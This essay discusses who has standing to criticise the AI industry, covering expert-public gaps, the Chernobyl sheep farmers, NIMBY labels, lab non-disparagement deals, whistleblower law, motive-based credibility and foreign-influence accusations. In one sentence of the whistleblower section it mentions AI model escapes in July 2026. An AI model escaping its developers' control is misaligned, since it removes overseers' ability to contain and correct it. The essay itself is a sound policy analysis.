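The experts in the first six rows were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, so nearly all of them had chosen to work on the technology, and three quarters expected to gain from it. Their answers therefore don't show that the public would worry less if it knew what experts know. An expert in training models has no special knowledge of who will profit from them. Experts also disagree in ways that technical knowledge can't easily explain. Pew Research Center found that 63% of the male experts but 36% of the female experts expected AI to be good for the country. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those who worked in business.

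The experts may still be right. They may well know more about what AI can do for medicine, for example. They were also less optimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62% of experts expecting fewer truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public. This is perhaps because experts had followed the progress of self-driving vehicles more closely.

The public's worry about AI doesn't seem to come from overestimating it. Stanford HAI cites forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts and ordinary people the same questions. The two groups agreed on only 9% of forecasts about AI's abilities, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

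Experts can also be too cautious. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the typical expert gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI's model proved one about a year later, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, as Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported. Things with a 10% chance do happen, so this doesn't discredit the experts. But the public had given much the same odds, so expertise brought no visible advantage on this question.

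The gap between experts and the public gives the public a reason to check particular beliefs about what AI can do, and experts a reason to ask whether they are generalising from their own prospects. It can't be used to judge whether AI will be good for the country, because that depends partly on who gains and on how much weight their gains deserve. The two groups hardly differ on regulation and trust, where a government might act. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that experts and the public share a distrust of both companies and government.

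### Three bases of standing

Knowledge is only one source of standing to criticise. Suppose a city council is deciding whether a data centre may run its generators at night. An acoustic engineer has standing through expertise, because she can work out how far the sound will carry. A man who sleeps 200 metres away has standing through exposure, even if he knows nothing about acoustics. A woman on the far side of the city will never hear the generators, but she has standing as a citizen, because the council acts in her name and spends her taxes.

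The engineer, the neighbour and the citizen are entitled to somewhat different things, but none of them has a veto merely because they have standing to criticise. The engineer's word should count for more on how loud the noise is, but for no more than anyone else's on whether the tax revenue is worth it. The neighbour is the best witness to whether he slept, but he could be wrong about what kept him awake. The citizen is entitled to an explanation and a vote, though he might reasonably lose the vote.

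The same limits apply to companies. An executive who has spent ten years building models is an expert on models, but that doesn't make him an expert on employment. When he predicts what will happen to jobs, economists are entitled to treat him as a non-expert with a large financial interest.

Exposure to a risk is less useful for distinguishing between critics when the subject is superintelligence. If safety-motivated critics are right about the danger, everyone alive is exposed to it, including billions of people who can't vote in the country where the labs are. That is a strong argument for listening to a wide range of people, but it doesn't help decide whose forecast to believe.

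### Sheep farmers and AIDS activists

People with exposure sometimes have expertise as well. The British sociologist Brian Wynne described the best-known case in "Misunderstood Misunderstanding" (1992). After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and said the ban would last about three weeks. Its scientists had assumed that the soil would bind the caesium, as lowland clay does. But plants kept absorbing it from the acid, peaty soil of the hills, and some restrictions in Britain lasted until 2012.

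The farmers couldn't have corrected the scientists' soil chemistry, but they knew about sheep. Officials suggested keeping the animals on the less contaminated grass in the valleys. The farmers replied that there was too little of it and that they needed it for the winter. Scientists then penned sheep on small plots to test whether spreading a mineral there would reduce the contamination. Farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason. Nobody had asked the farmers beforehand. The officials had also sounded far too certain, and they lost a good deal of trust when the three weeks turned into years.

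American AIDS activists had to acquire much of their expertise, as the sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996). In the late 1980s, researchers tested AIDS drugs by giving some patients a placebo, often barring everyone in the trial from other medicines, and counting deaths. Activists objected that this was cruel and produced bad data, because desperate patients were sharing pills, having capsules analysed to find out whether they had the placebo, and secretly taking other drugs. Members of groups such as ACT UP taught themselves virology and statistics until they could argue the point with researchers, and some leading statisticians came to agree with them. Trials began to admit a wider range of patients, and activists gained seats on the committees that planned them.

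The activists weren't always right. They had pressed for faster drug approval, and in 1993 a large European trial found that giving AZT to people without symptoms brought no lasting benefit. Some concluded that they had asked for too little evidence. In 1994 one group of activists urged the government not to approve a new drug too quickly, and other activists were furious. Epstein also pointed out that many of the leading activists were educated, well-connected white men, and had become a kind of expert class within their own movement.

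These cases show that listening to outsiders can improve a decision, even if all that matters is getting the facts right. But the cases are famous because the outsiders had a point. Unfounded complaints, such as residents' objections to a harmless radio mast, rarely become the subject of a celebrated study, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often lay critics are correct.

### How far participation should go

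Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, worried that their colleagues had drawn too broad a lesson from such cases. In "The Third Wave of Science Studies" (2002), they accepted that experts had often shut out people who deserved a say, but asked where participation in technical decisions should stop. They called this the problem of extension.

Collins and Evans base their answer on what people can do. Some people know enough to contribute to a field, others can talk intelligently with its practitioners but cannot do the work, and most can do neither. On this view, the Cumbrian farmers belonged in the discussion because they were experts on hill sheep, though their expertise came from experience rather than diplomas. Collins and Evans disliked the phrase "lay expertise" for that reason. Someone who merely lived nearby, or cared a great deal, would have full rights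 in the political part of the decision but no special claim on the technical part.

This limit is sensible, and it applies to researchers as well as residents. A resident's fear of losing sleep doesn't make her an authority on whether engineers could control a superintelligent system, and a machine learning researcher has no particular authority on a town's water mains.

Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, replied in 2003 that somebody first has to decide which questions are technical. A company might ask whether a data centre will stay within its water permit, and an engineer can answer that. Residents might ask whether their town should use its water for a data centre at all. If officials consider only the first question, they exclude the residents before any expert speaks. This is a good objection, but the distinction still holds. Once people have agreed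 to ask how many litres a day the centre will use, they should ask someone with the skills to measure that.

Collins and Evans's scheme is harder to apply to superintelligence, since nobody has experience controlling a system that doesn't exist. Researchers who work on today's models have the closest experience, but they disagree widely, so deferring to experts still requires choosing among them.

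### "Not in my back yard"

Critics of local opposition use the label NIMBY, short for "not in my back yard", for people whose standing to object comes from living near a project. The label implies that they want the thing built, but somewhere else. The accusation is of selfishness more than ignorance, on the view that everyone wants electricity or cloud computing but each town hopes another will put up with the buildings. Gallup used the phrase for the opposition it found to local data centres.

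Taken strictly, the label needs evidence of two opinions. The person has to support data centres in general and oppose any nearby for selfish reasons. Maarten Wolsink, a Dutch geographer who studied wind farms, argued in "Wind Power and the NIMBY-Myth" (2000) that few opponents fit. He distinguished four kinds of resistance, which carry over easily to data centres:

- Some people like the technology but would fight any project near their own homes. Only they are NIMBYs in the strict sense.
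- Some reject the technology everywhere.
- Some start out in favour and turn against it because of how the developer or the authorities behave during planning.
- Some object to a faulty plan and would accept a better one in the same place.

A developer who uses one label for all four groups will probably choose the wrong response. Money might satisfy someone in the first group but insult someone in the third, who is angry about secrecy, as many residents of Peculiar were when they learned of their officials' confidentiality agreements. The British researcher Patrick Devine-Wright added in "Rethinking NIMBYism" (2009) that what looks like selfishness is often attachment to a place. People may defend a view or a village much as they would a family home, and studies of house prices don't measure that attachment.

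Critics of the label can also go too far. Leah Stokes (2016) found that Ontario's wind turbine policy was popular overall, but the governing party lost between 4% and 10% of the vote in areas close to turbines, so nearness clearly matters. In *Neighborhood Defenders* (2019), Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer found that people who spoke about new housing at planning meetings in Massachusetts were older than other residents and more likely to own their homes, and only about 15% of them supported the housing. A council that listens only to the people who attend may badly misjudge what the town wants. That objection has less force against the ballots of November 2026, in which voters backed nearly every measure to restrict data centres.

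A neighbour who opposes a data centre for selfish reasons may still have measured its noise correctly. The NIMBY charge is therefore best used to ask where it would be fair to build data centres if every town refuses them, and what the rest of the country owes the people who live beside them. A critic who uses cloud services every day ought to have some answer. When these questions go unanswered, developers tend to build where residents have the least power to refuse.

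### Insiders and the charge of disloyalty

When an employee of a frontier lab criticises the AI industry, the usual complaint is that she owes her employer loyalty, because she accepted a salary and access to secrets and her colleagues trusted her. Nobody can plausibly say that she doesn't understand AI.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyal members put off leaving, and so have more reason to complain. On this view, an employee who argues with her managers for a year before she resigns may have been more loyal than a colleague who took another job without objecting. But voice works best when exit is a credible threat, and an employer can weaken both by making it expensive for employees to leave and then speak out.

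Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported this in Vox in May of that year. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. For many, those shares were worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

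Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known of the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Piper then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take shares back, some of which bore Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises. In July of that year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

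Agreements that bar former employees from criticising a company do damage even if the company never enforces them. Outsiders might otherwise take former employees' silence as a sign that all is well, but they can learn nothing from it when a contract could explain it. OpenAI's reputation suffered too, because former employees who had nothing bad to say could no longer prove it.

### The right to warn

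In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of frontier labs published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were perfectly legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

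1. The company will not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or take away earned pay because of it.
2. It will give employees an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise such concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not punish someone who reveals confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

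The first principle is easy to defend, because it would do an honest company little harm beyond some embarrassment. The fourth is much harder to defend, because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. The Future of Life Institute, itself a critic of the labs, reported in its 2025 *AI Safety Index* that OpenAI was the only leading company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

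### The employers' case for confidentiality

Companies have serious reasons to keep some things secret. A rival could copy a training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A thief could use details of a lab's security to steal a model. If testers discover that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, publishing the exact method would be reckless, and most critics motivated by safety would agree.

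Secrecy can help internal criticism, because a safety team that expects its memos to leak will write fewer of them or ask a lawyer to soften them first. An employee who leaks may also lack relevant information, for example by reading an alarming test result without knowing that another team had fixed the fault the week before.

The arguments for confidentiality agreements, which protect information, don't support non-disparagement agreements, which forbid opinions, including opinions based on what everyone already knows. A former employee who says "I think the company is reckless" hasn't revealed any methods or helped anyone steal them. Most of the criticism from people who resigned in autumn 2026 was of this kind.

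Cases in the middle are hard to judge. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking. He says the leak was a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, and that the company's actual grievance was a memo he had sent the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who was right, which is the best argument for giving a third party the power to examine the documents.

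### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California provides such a third party for some employees. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, developers of the largest models may not punish certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or managers who can act on it. They also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An employee who sues and wins can recover legal fees.

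SB 53 accommodates most of the employers' case, since it protects employees who report to the attorney general but not those who go to the press, where a trade secret could become public. It is also narrow, covering only employees, not contractors, whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. An employee who wanted to report the model escapes of July 2026 would have had to argue that the escapes pointed to a danger on that scale, or that the company had broken some other part of the act.

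The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would reach further, covering contractors as well as employees nationwide. It would protect reports of weak security and of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even where nobody had broken a law. Workers could seek reinstatement and double their lost pay, and no contract could waive those rights. The bill would not protect disclosures to the public, so it would only partly meet the fourth demand of the right-to-warn letter. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

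## Good faith, hidden motives and claims of foreign influence

A critic who knows the technology well and has every right to speak may still be hiding a motive. A rival company may be paying her, or she may want an outcome she never mentions. People who can't fault a critic's knowledge often question her motives instead.

Sam Altman published a post in April 2026 after a man threw a firebomb at his home. In it, he said that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern and was valid, and that "we welcome good-faith criticism and debate", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026). He also called the public's fear of AI justified and said he empathised with anti-technology sentiments.

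It was generous of him to write that that week. But he welcomed only criticism made in good faith, and he did not say how a critic could show it. A company that decides for itself who is arguing in good faith can welcome criticism in general and still dismiss every critic.

### What good faith looks like from outside

Good faith requires sincerity, candour about one's reasons and openness to correction, and a person can have some of these without the others. A campaigner may sincerely believe that a data centre will spoil her town, but talk about water because it wins more votes than her real objection, which is the view from her home. Another may be sincere and open about his reasons but unwilling to be corrected.

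Nobody can observe belief directly, but some signs of good faith are visible to outsiders:

- The critic makes claims specific enough to check and says where they came from. Andy Masley could test the water figure in *Empire of AI* because Karen Hao sent him her source.
- She corrects mistakes as publicly as she made them.
- She says what would satisfy her, and stops complaining about that point when she gets it.
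- She reveals her interests before someone else discovers them.
- She holds her own side to the standard she applies to her opponents.

A skilled fraud could fake most of these signs of good faith, and an honest resident might fail to show several of them at a crowded meeting because she is frightened and has no lawyer. Politeness is even less reliable, since a lobbyist may be courteous because it is his job, and a sincere man may shout because he hasn't slept for a week.

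The same signs apply to companies. Altman wrote in his post that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. In his Platformer column *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, the journalist Casey Newton compares this with OpenAI's lobbying. The company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards that the governor vetoed, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

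Lobbying is part of democratic politics, as Newton partly concedes. But a company that praises democratic control but keeps opposing specific attempts to exercise it should name a binding rule it would accept, then support that rule when a legislature proposes it.

Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. A reader might reasonably take this into account when judging Newton's claim that Altman's appeal for calm is hollow, but it doesn't change what OpenAI told legislators, which anyone can look up.

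### Who should judge

A person or company under criticism is a poor judge of the critic's good faith, because a finding of bad faith would be convenient for them. The critic's allies are also poor judges. In ordinary debate, nobody needs to decide whether a critic is acting in good faith. A company can presume good faith until the critic's conduct gives it a reason not to. Even then, it should usually answer the claim, because other people have heard it and may believe it.

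Dishonest people can exploit this presumption. Someone might send a council 5,000 comments under invented names. This is a form of astroturfing, which means presenting a paid or centrally organised campaign as a spontaneous one. The council can't answer each comment individually, but it can reply once to the argument they share and ignore how many there are.

An independent body, normally a court, should decide whether someone acted in bad faith when that finding would have legal consequences, such as a search of their messages or a prosecution. It should base its decision on evidence that the accused person can see and answer.

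### When a motive matters

A small calculation shows why a critic's bad motive is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a critic says that an AI company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, and a reader who knows nothing else puts the chance that this is true at 0.3. How far the critic's statement should change the reader's mind depends on how likely the critic was to make it in either case. If *a* is the chance that she would say it if it were true, and *b* the chance that she would say it if it were false, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

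0.3*a* ÷ (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*)

| What the reader learns | Chance of this if the claim is true (*a*) | Chance if it is false (*b*) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested critic makes the claim | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| A critic with a grudge makes the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| A critic makes the claim because a rival pays her to, true or not | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| A document turns up that is ten times likelier if the claim is true | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
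| The company itself admits it | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The paid critic's word should neither raise nor lower the probability that the claim is true, because she would have said the same thing either way. If she then produces the document, the reader should put the probability at 0.81, just as he would if the disinterested critic had found it. A critic's motive affects how far to trust her word, but not how much weight to give evidence that anyone can check.

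The company's admission has the largest effect because companies rarely confess to things they haven't done. Knowing a speaker's motive can therefore make a statement more credible if the statement goes against that motive.

Motive does affect how strongly a document supports a claim in one way. A paid critic may have searched through thousands of files for the one that looks worst, and might well have found a damaging one even if the company had run the test. If the document is only twice as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.46 instead of 0.81. The sensible response is to ask for the rest of the files.

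Much of the argument about AI mixes testimony with evidence. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and described what his colleagues privately feared, most readers had to take his word for it, so it mattered that he had given up shares to leave. He also compared the company's published safeguards with the dangers of superintelligence, and readers could examine that comparison themselves. Motive also matters when people choose whom to trust with future decisions. A town might accept a rival firm's noise measurements after checking them but still refuse to let that firm write the noise rules.

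### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when firms turn rules that should restrain them to their own advantage. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called one version of this "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same bans because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays.

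Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Campaigns for regulation bring together sincere believers and people who expect to profit.
2. In AI, the believers fear disaster. The profiteers are heads of large AI companies, who want the government to approve a few firms and shut out start-ups and openly published models.
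3. The profiteers usually get what they want, because they are more practical than the believers. Andreessen's example is the reform of American banking after 2008, which he says left the biggest banks bigger.
4. Fear of AI will therefore produce a protected cartel.

He added that people who receive salaries or grants to warn about AI are probably bootleggers too. But he also wrote that attacking people's motives was not enough, and argued that the dangers were mostly unreal.

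Some evidence from outside banking supports the third step. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%. The market among those suppliers also became more concentrated, and Google gained market share relative to smaller firms. Altman had proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, so Andreessen had some basis for his warning. His argument is a good reason to examine who would bear the cost of a rule.

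Even if some AI companies would profit from regulation, that is no reason to think that AI is safe. Bootleggers profit from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, but their profits aren't evidence about whether drinking on Sundays does harm. The argument that regulation serves companies' interests also fits some proposals much better than others. A company might gain from an expensive licence that its smaller rivals can't afford, but it would be odd for one to seek a ban on training its own next model, which is roughly what PauseAI demands.

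Andreessen also has a financial interest, because his firm invests in AI companies, many of which would save money if governments passed no rules. By his own test, he is a bootlegger on the side opposing regulation. Like the paid critic in the example, he deserves to have his argument examined on its merits and his word given little weight.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had admitted he was deeply afraid of the technology. Clark said he found the attack perplexing. A week later Dario Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company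 had supported exempting small firms from California's SB 53.

Outsiders cannot settle what Anthropic's founders privately want, but they can read SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That group includes Anthropic and its largest rivals but very few start-ups. A company trying to crush small competitors would probably have asked for a different law. Sacks could answer that legislators may lower the threshold later, and that dozens of different state laws are harder for a small firm to follow than for a large one. Those are fair objections to state regulation, but they do not depend on Anthropic's motives.

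Anthropic could also benefit indirectly, since a reputation for caution may attract worried customers. However, its relations with the federal government have been bad. *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Altoona Mirror, mentions that the Pentagon tried to label the company a security risk and that the government temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. If Anthropic has been trying to capture its regulators, it has not been very successful, but that doesn't show it hasn't tried.

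OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, made a similar charge in a memo to staff around the time of Altman's post. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, assumed that she was sincere but said the company's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic.

The memo also accused Anthropic of inflating its annualised revenue by $8 billion. Platformer examined the claim and could not confirm the figure. It found that the companies have different agreements with their cloud partners, so each could defend its own way of counting revenue. Dresser's job is to win customers from Anthropic, so her claims about its motives are weak evidence. Her job matters much less for the accounting claim, because outsiders can at least partly check it by comparing the methods.

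### Who pays the critics

A few wealthy donors provide much of the money for work on AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 Politico reported that the organisation had funded a programme that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and government agencies. Some people worried that legislators would take advice from fellows they thought were neutral, when a donor with strong opinions about AI had paid for their positions.

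Coefficient Giving publishes its grants, but a voter who reads about a bill is unlikely to search a foundation's database for the people who helped draft it. Anyone giving advice while funded by such a grant should say so at the time.

Donors can choose people who already agree with them, so they seldom need to pay anyone to change their mind. The critics they support may therefore be completely sincere. But the public will hear from more of them than it otherwise would, and may mistake one donor's preferences for wide agreement. In the earlier example, three disinterested critics who reached the same conclusion independently would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.96. If two of them were repeating the third, it would rise only to 0.63. Ten organisations with one funder probably fall between these two cases, because the same funder chose them but their staff can still think for themselves.

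The donors' financial interests are also more complicated than Andreessen suggests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helped found the Future of Life Institute. A donor with shares in a frontier lab might gain from mild regulation that burdened its competitors, but he would probably lose a lot of money if the institute got the prohibition it wants.

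### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a court case to find out who was behind some of its critics. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company, which began as a nonprofit, from changing its structure, and OpenAI had countersued. Its lawyers then subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company.

One of these was Encode, a small group that supported SB 53. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said it demanded his private communications about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him to identify everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. Platformer describes the demands as part of an inquiry into whether Musk was directing or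 influencing nonprofits.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that it was natural to ask who was funding groups that joined a competitor's lawsuit. He also said such demands were routine in litigation. Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

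OpenAI had some grounds for its suspicion. Musk owned a rival AI company, and in 2015 he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. If he had paid for a supposedly independent brief, the judge would have had good reason to want to know. To find out, OpenAI needed only to ask Encode about its funders and its contacts with Musk.

The demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify. Encode's support for a state bill had little to do with whether OpenAI could lawfully restructure, and people may stop confiding in an advocacy group if a company can read what they wrote. A demand that takes OpenAI's lawyers an afternoon to write might also occupy a group of three people for weeks.

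Even proof of Musk's involvement would have helped OpenAI less than it seemed to expect. The critics argued that a charity's assets should remain devoted to its charitable purpose. That argument depends on OpenAI's founding documents and charity law, which a court can examine regardless of who paid for the brief.

### Industry money in the midterms

The AI industry also pays people to make its case. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include Andreessen's firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. It prefers a single, light national framework to separate state laws. By February 2026, Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees for state elections.

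That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group founded by two former members of Congress that supports stronger safeguards. Fundraising continued until the November elections, so the final totals will be higher. On these early figures, the two efforts against strict state rules had about $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. Public First Action had other donors too, but as a nonprofit it doesn't have to name them. Platformer noted in April that Anthropic said its donations could not be used to influence federal elections.

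If a grant from Moskovitz discredits a safety researcher, then a donation from Brockman also discredits an advertisement for Leading the Future. The source of the money doesn't determine who is right, but the size of the sums is a reason to worry about who gets heard. A neighbour who has accurately measured the noise from a data centre can't easily compete with a nine-figure advertising budget.

Leading the Future has been less open about its real reasons. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. The committee ran advertisements attacking him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. Bores had worked there, and said he left because of the immigration contract. It is hard to believe that a committee whose backers include a Palantir founder opposed him for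 working at Palantir. To be honest with voters, it should have criticised his AI law instead.

### What counts as foreign influence

Claims of foreign influence make the charge of a hidden motive more serious because they add an accusation of disloyalty to one of dishonesty. They also tend to blur the differences between a foreign government being pleased by a protest, spreading its message, paying for it, and giving orders to its organisers. China could easily be pleased by American opposition to data centres without having done anything to cause it.

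Claims of foreign influence should meet the same standard whether they concern critics or companies. An Abu Dhabi investment fund owns part of OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, but few people conclude that either company takes orders from the Gulf. They would want evidence of influence over particular decisions. Accusations that a residents' group is working for Beijing should require the same kind of evidence.

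The best public evidence of Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). The company banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it judged likely to have come from China. The users wrote prompts in simplified Chinese. They used software to hide their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

One group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought the operators probably belonged to a private company that worked for provincial governments. The group posted on X with links to real news stories about the price of power capacity. Its hashtags included "#datacentersuccess", even though the campaign was against data centres. The group also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

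The other group mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI linked the group to a network of accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

Hardly anyone noticed either campaign. OpenAI wrote that most of the posts it found in the second had "little or no observable engagement", and placed that campaign in the lowest category of a scale of how far such operations spread. It found no meaningful spread of the data centre campaign beyond the operators' own activity. It also described the debate the operators had tried to join as legitimate.

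Outsiders can't inspect the prompts, so they have to take OpenAI's word for much of this. The company needs data centres and would benefit if people associated opponents of data centres with China, so its account of who the operators were calls for some caution. But it had little reason to play down the campaign's effect, so its finding that the campaign had little reach deserves more trust.

The finding is limited because OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT but not with Chinese models, which it says China's strategy for such operations favours. Other campaigns may have done better without OpenAI knowing. Even so, they would not necessarily explain why residents of Peculiar were organising against a data centre in 2024, or why most Americans told Gallup they would oppose one nearby.

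The Chinese operators had also chosen a complaint with some truth in it. The independent monitor of the PJM grid had already found that data centres were adding billions of dollars to the cost of securing power capacity there. That finding came from the monitor's own work, so the Chinese accounts have no bearing on whether it is accurate.

### Congress and the search for a paymaster

Three days after OpenAI published its report, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the administration to investigate. They claimed there was "strong evidence" that foreign campaigns linked to China explained at least part of the opposition to data centres (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*). This claim would be hard to disprove, because it would be true even if the campaigns had persuaded only one reader. OpenAI's evidence doesn't support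 a much larger effect.

On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, made his own request for a Justice Department investigation. Cotton (2026) granted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, but cited reports that a network led by the Chinese Communist Party was trying to manipulate opinion. According to *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026), his main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American technology entrepreneur who lives in Shanghai. Cotton said that American nonprofits in Singham's network had spent years producing material against AI infrastructure, and that the Chinese government was their "ultimate paymaster".

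The New York Times reported in 2023 that Singham financed left-wing groups around the world and worked closely with Chinese state media. He denied following instructions from any government or party. If Beijing pays for a group's articles about data centres, readers ought to know, and an investigation with proper legal limits is a reasonable way to find out. Cotton complained that prosecutors had charged none of these groups under the law on foreign agents. The lack of charges might mean that prosecutors had been slow or that the groups had not broken that law.

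Even a proven link would discredit only the groups that took the money, and only on claims they ask people to take on trust. Residents who attend a zoning hearing because they can hear a data center's generators may never have read anything Singham funded.

### The "cells" in Utah

The investor Kevin O'Leary, who appears on the television programme *Shark Tank*, went much further than Cotton and named his opponents. He is behind a planned data centre in Box Elder County, Utah, that could cost $100 billion. On 11 May 2026 he told a Fox Business interviewer that data scientists he had hired had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party. He identified them as the advocacy group Alliance for a Better Utah and the firm Elevate Strategies, according to the complaint that they and others later filed, *Alliance for a Better Utah v. O'Leary* (2026). The two organisations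 say in the complaint that they had barely been involved in the dispute over the data centre.

The advocacy group's communications director said O'Leary had also claimed to have evidence of millions of dollars coming from the party. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous ten years. The documents could not rule out a payment in 2026, but they made the story much less likely. O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment.

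On 25 June Kevin O'Leary posted a statement saying "I have no evidence" that China or its ruling party funded the groups or the three people he named. KSL's *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News* reported that the groups sued him and Fox News for defamation in July. Fox told Fortune that it had corrected the record on every programme where he made the comments and would defend itself vigorously. O'Leary's spokesman said that O'Leary had clarified his remarks weeks earlier and that the groups had refused an offer to talk.

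O'Leary stood to gain from his claim, and he asked viewers to trust an analysis they couldn't see. His retraction counts in his favour, though it came more than six weeks after millions of people might have heard the accusation. If he had published the analysis in May, others could have found its faults in a day or two.

Alliance for Better Utah, the group O'Leary accused, answered with a joke, *The only foreign interest in this data center is Kevin from Canada*. It was a good joke and easy to forgive as a reply to an insult, but as an argument it repeats O'Leary's mistake, because his nationality has no bearing on whether Utah should approve the project.

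### The president's posts and the Justice Department's notice

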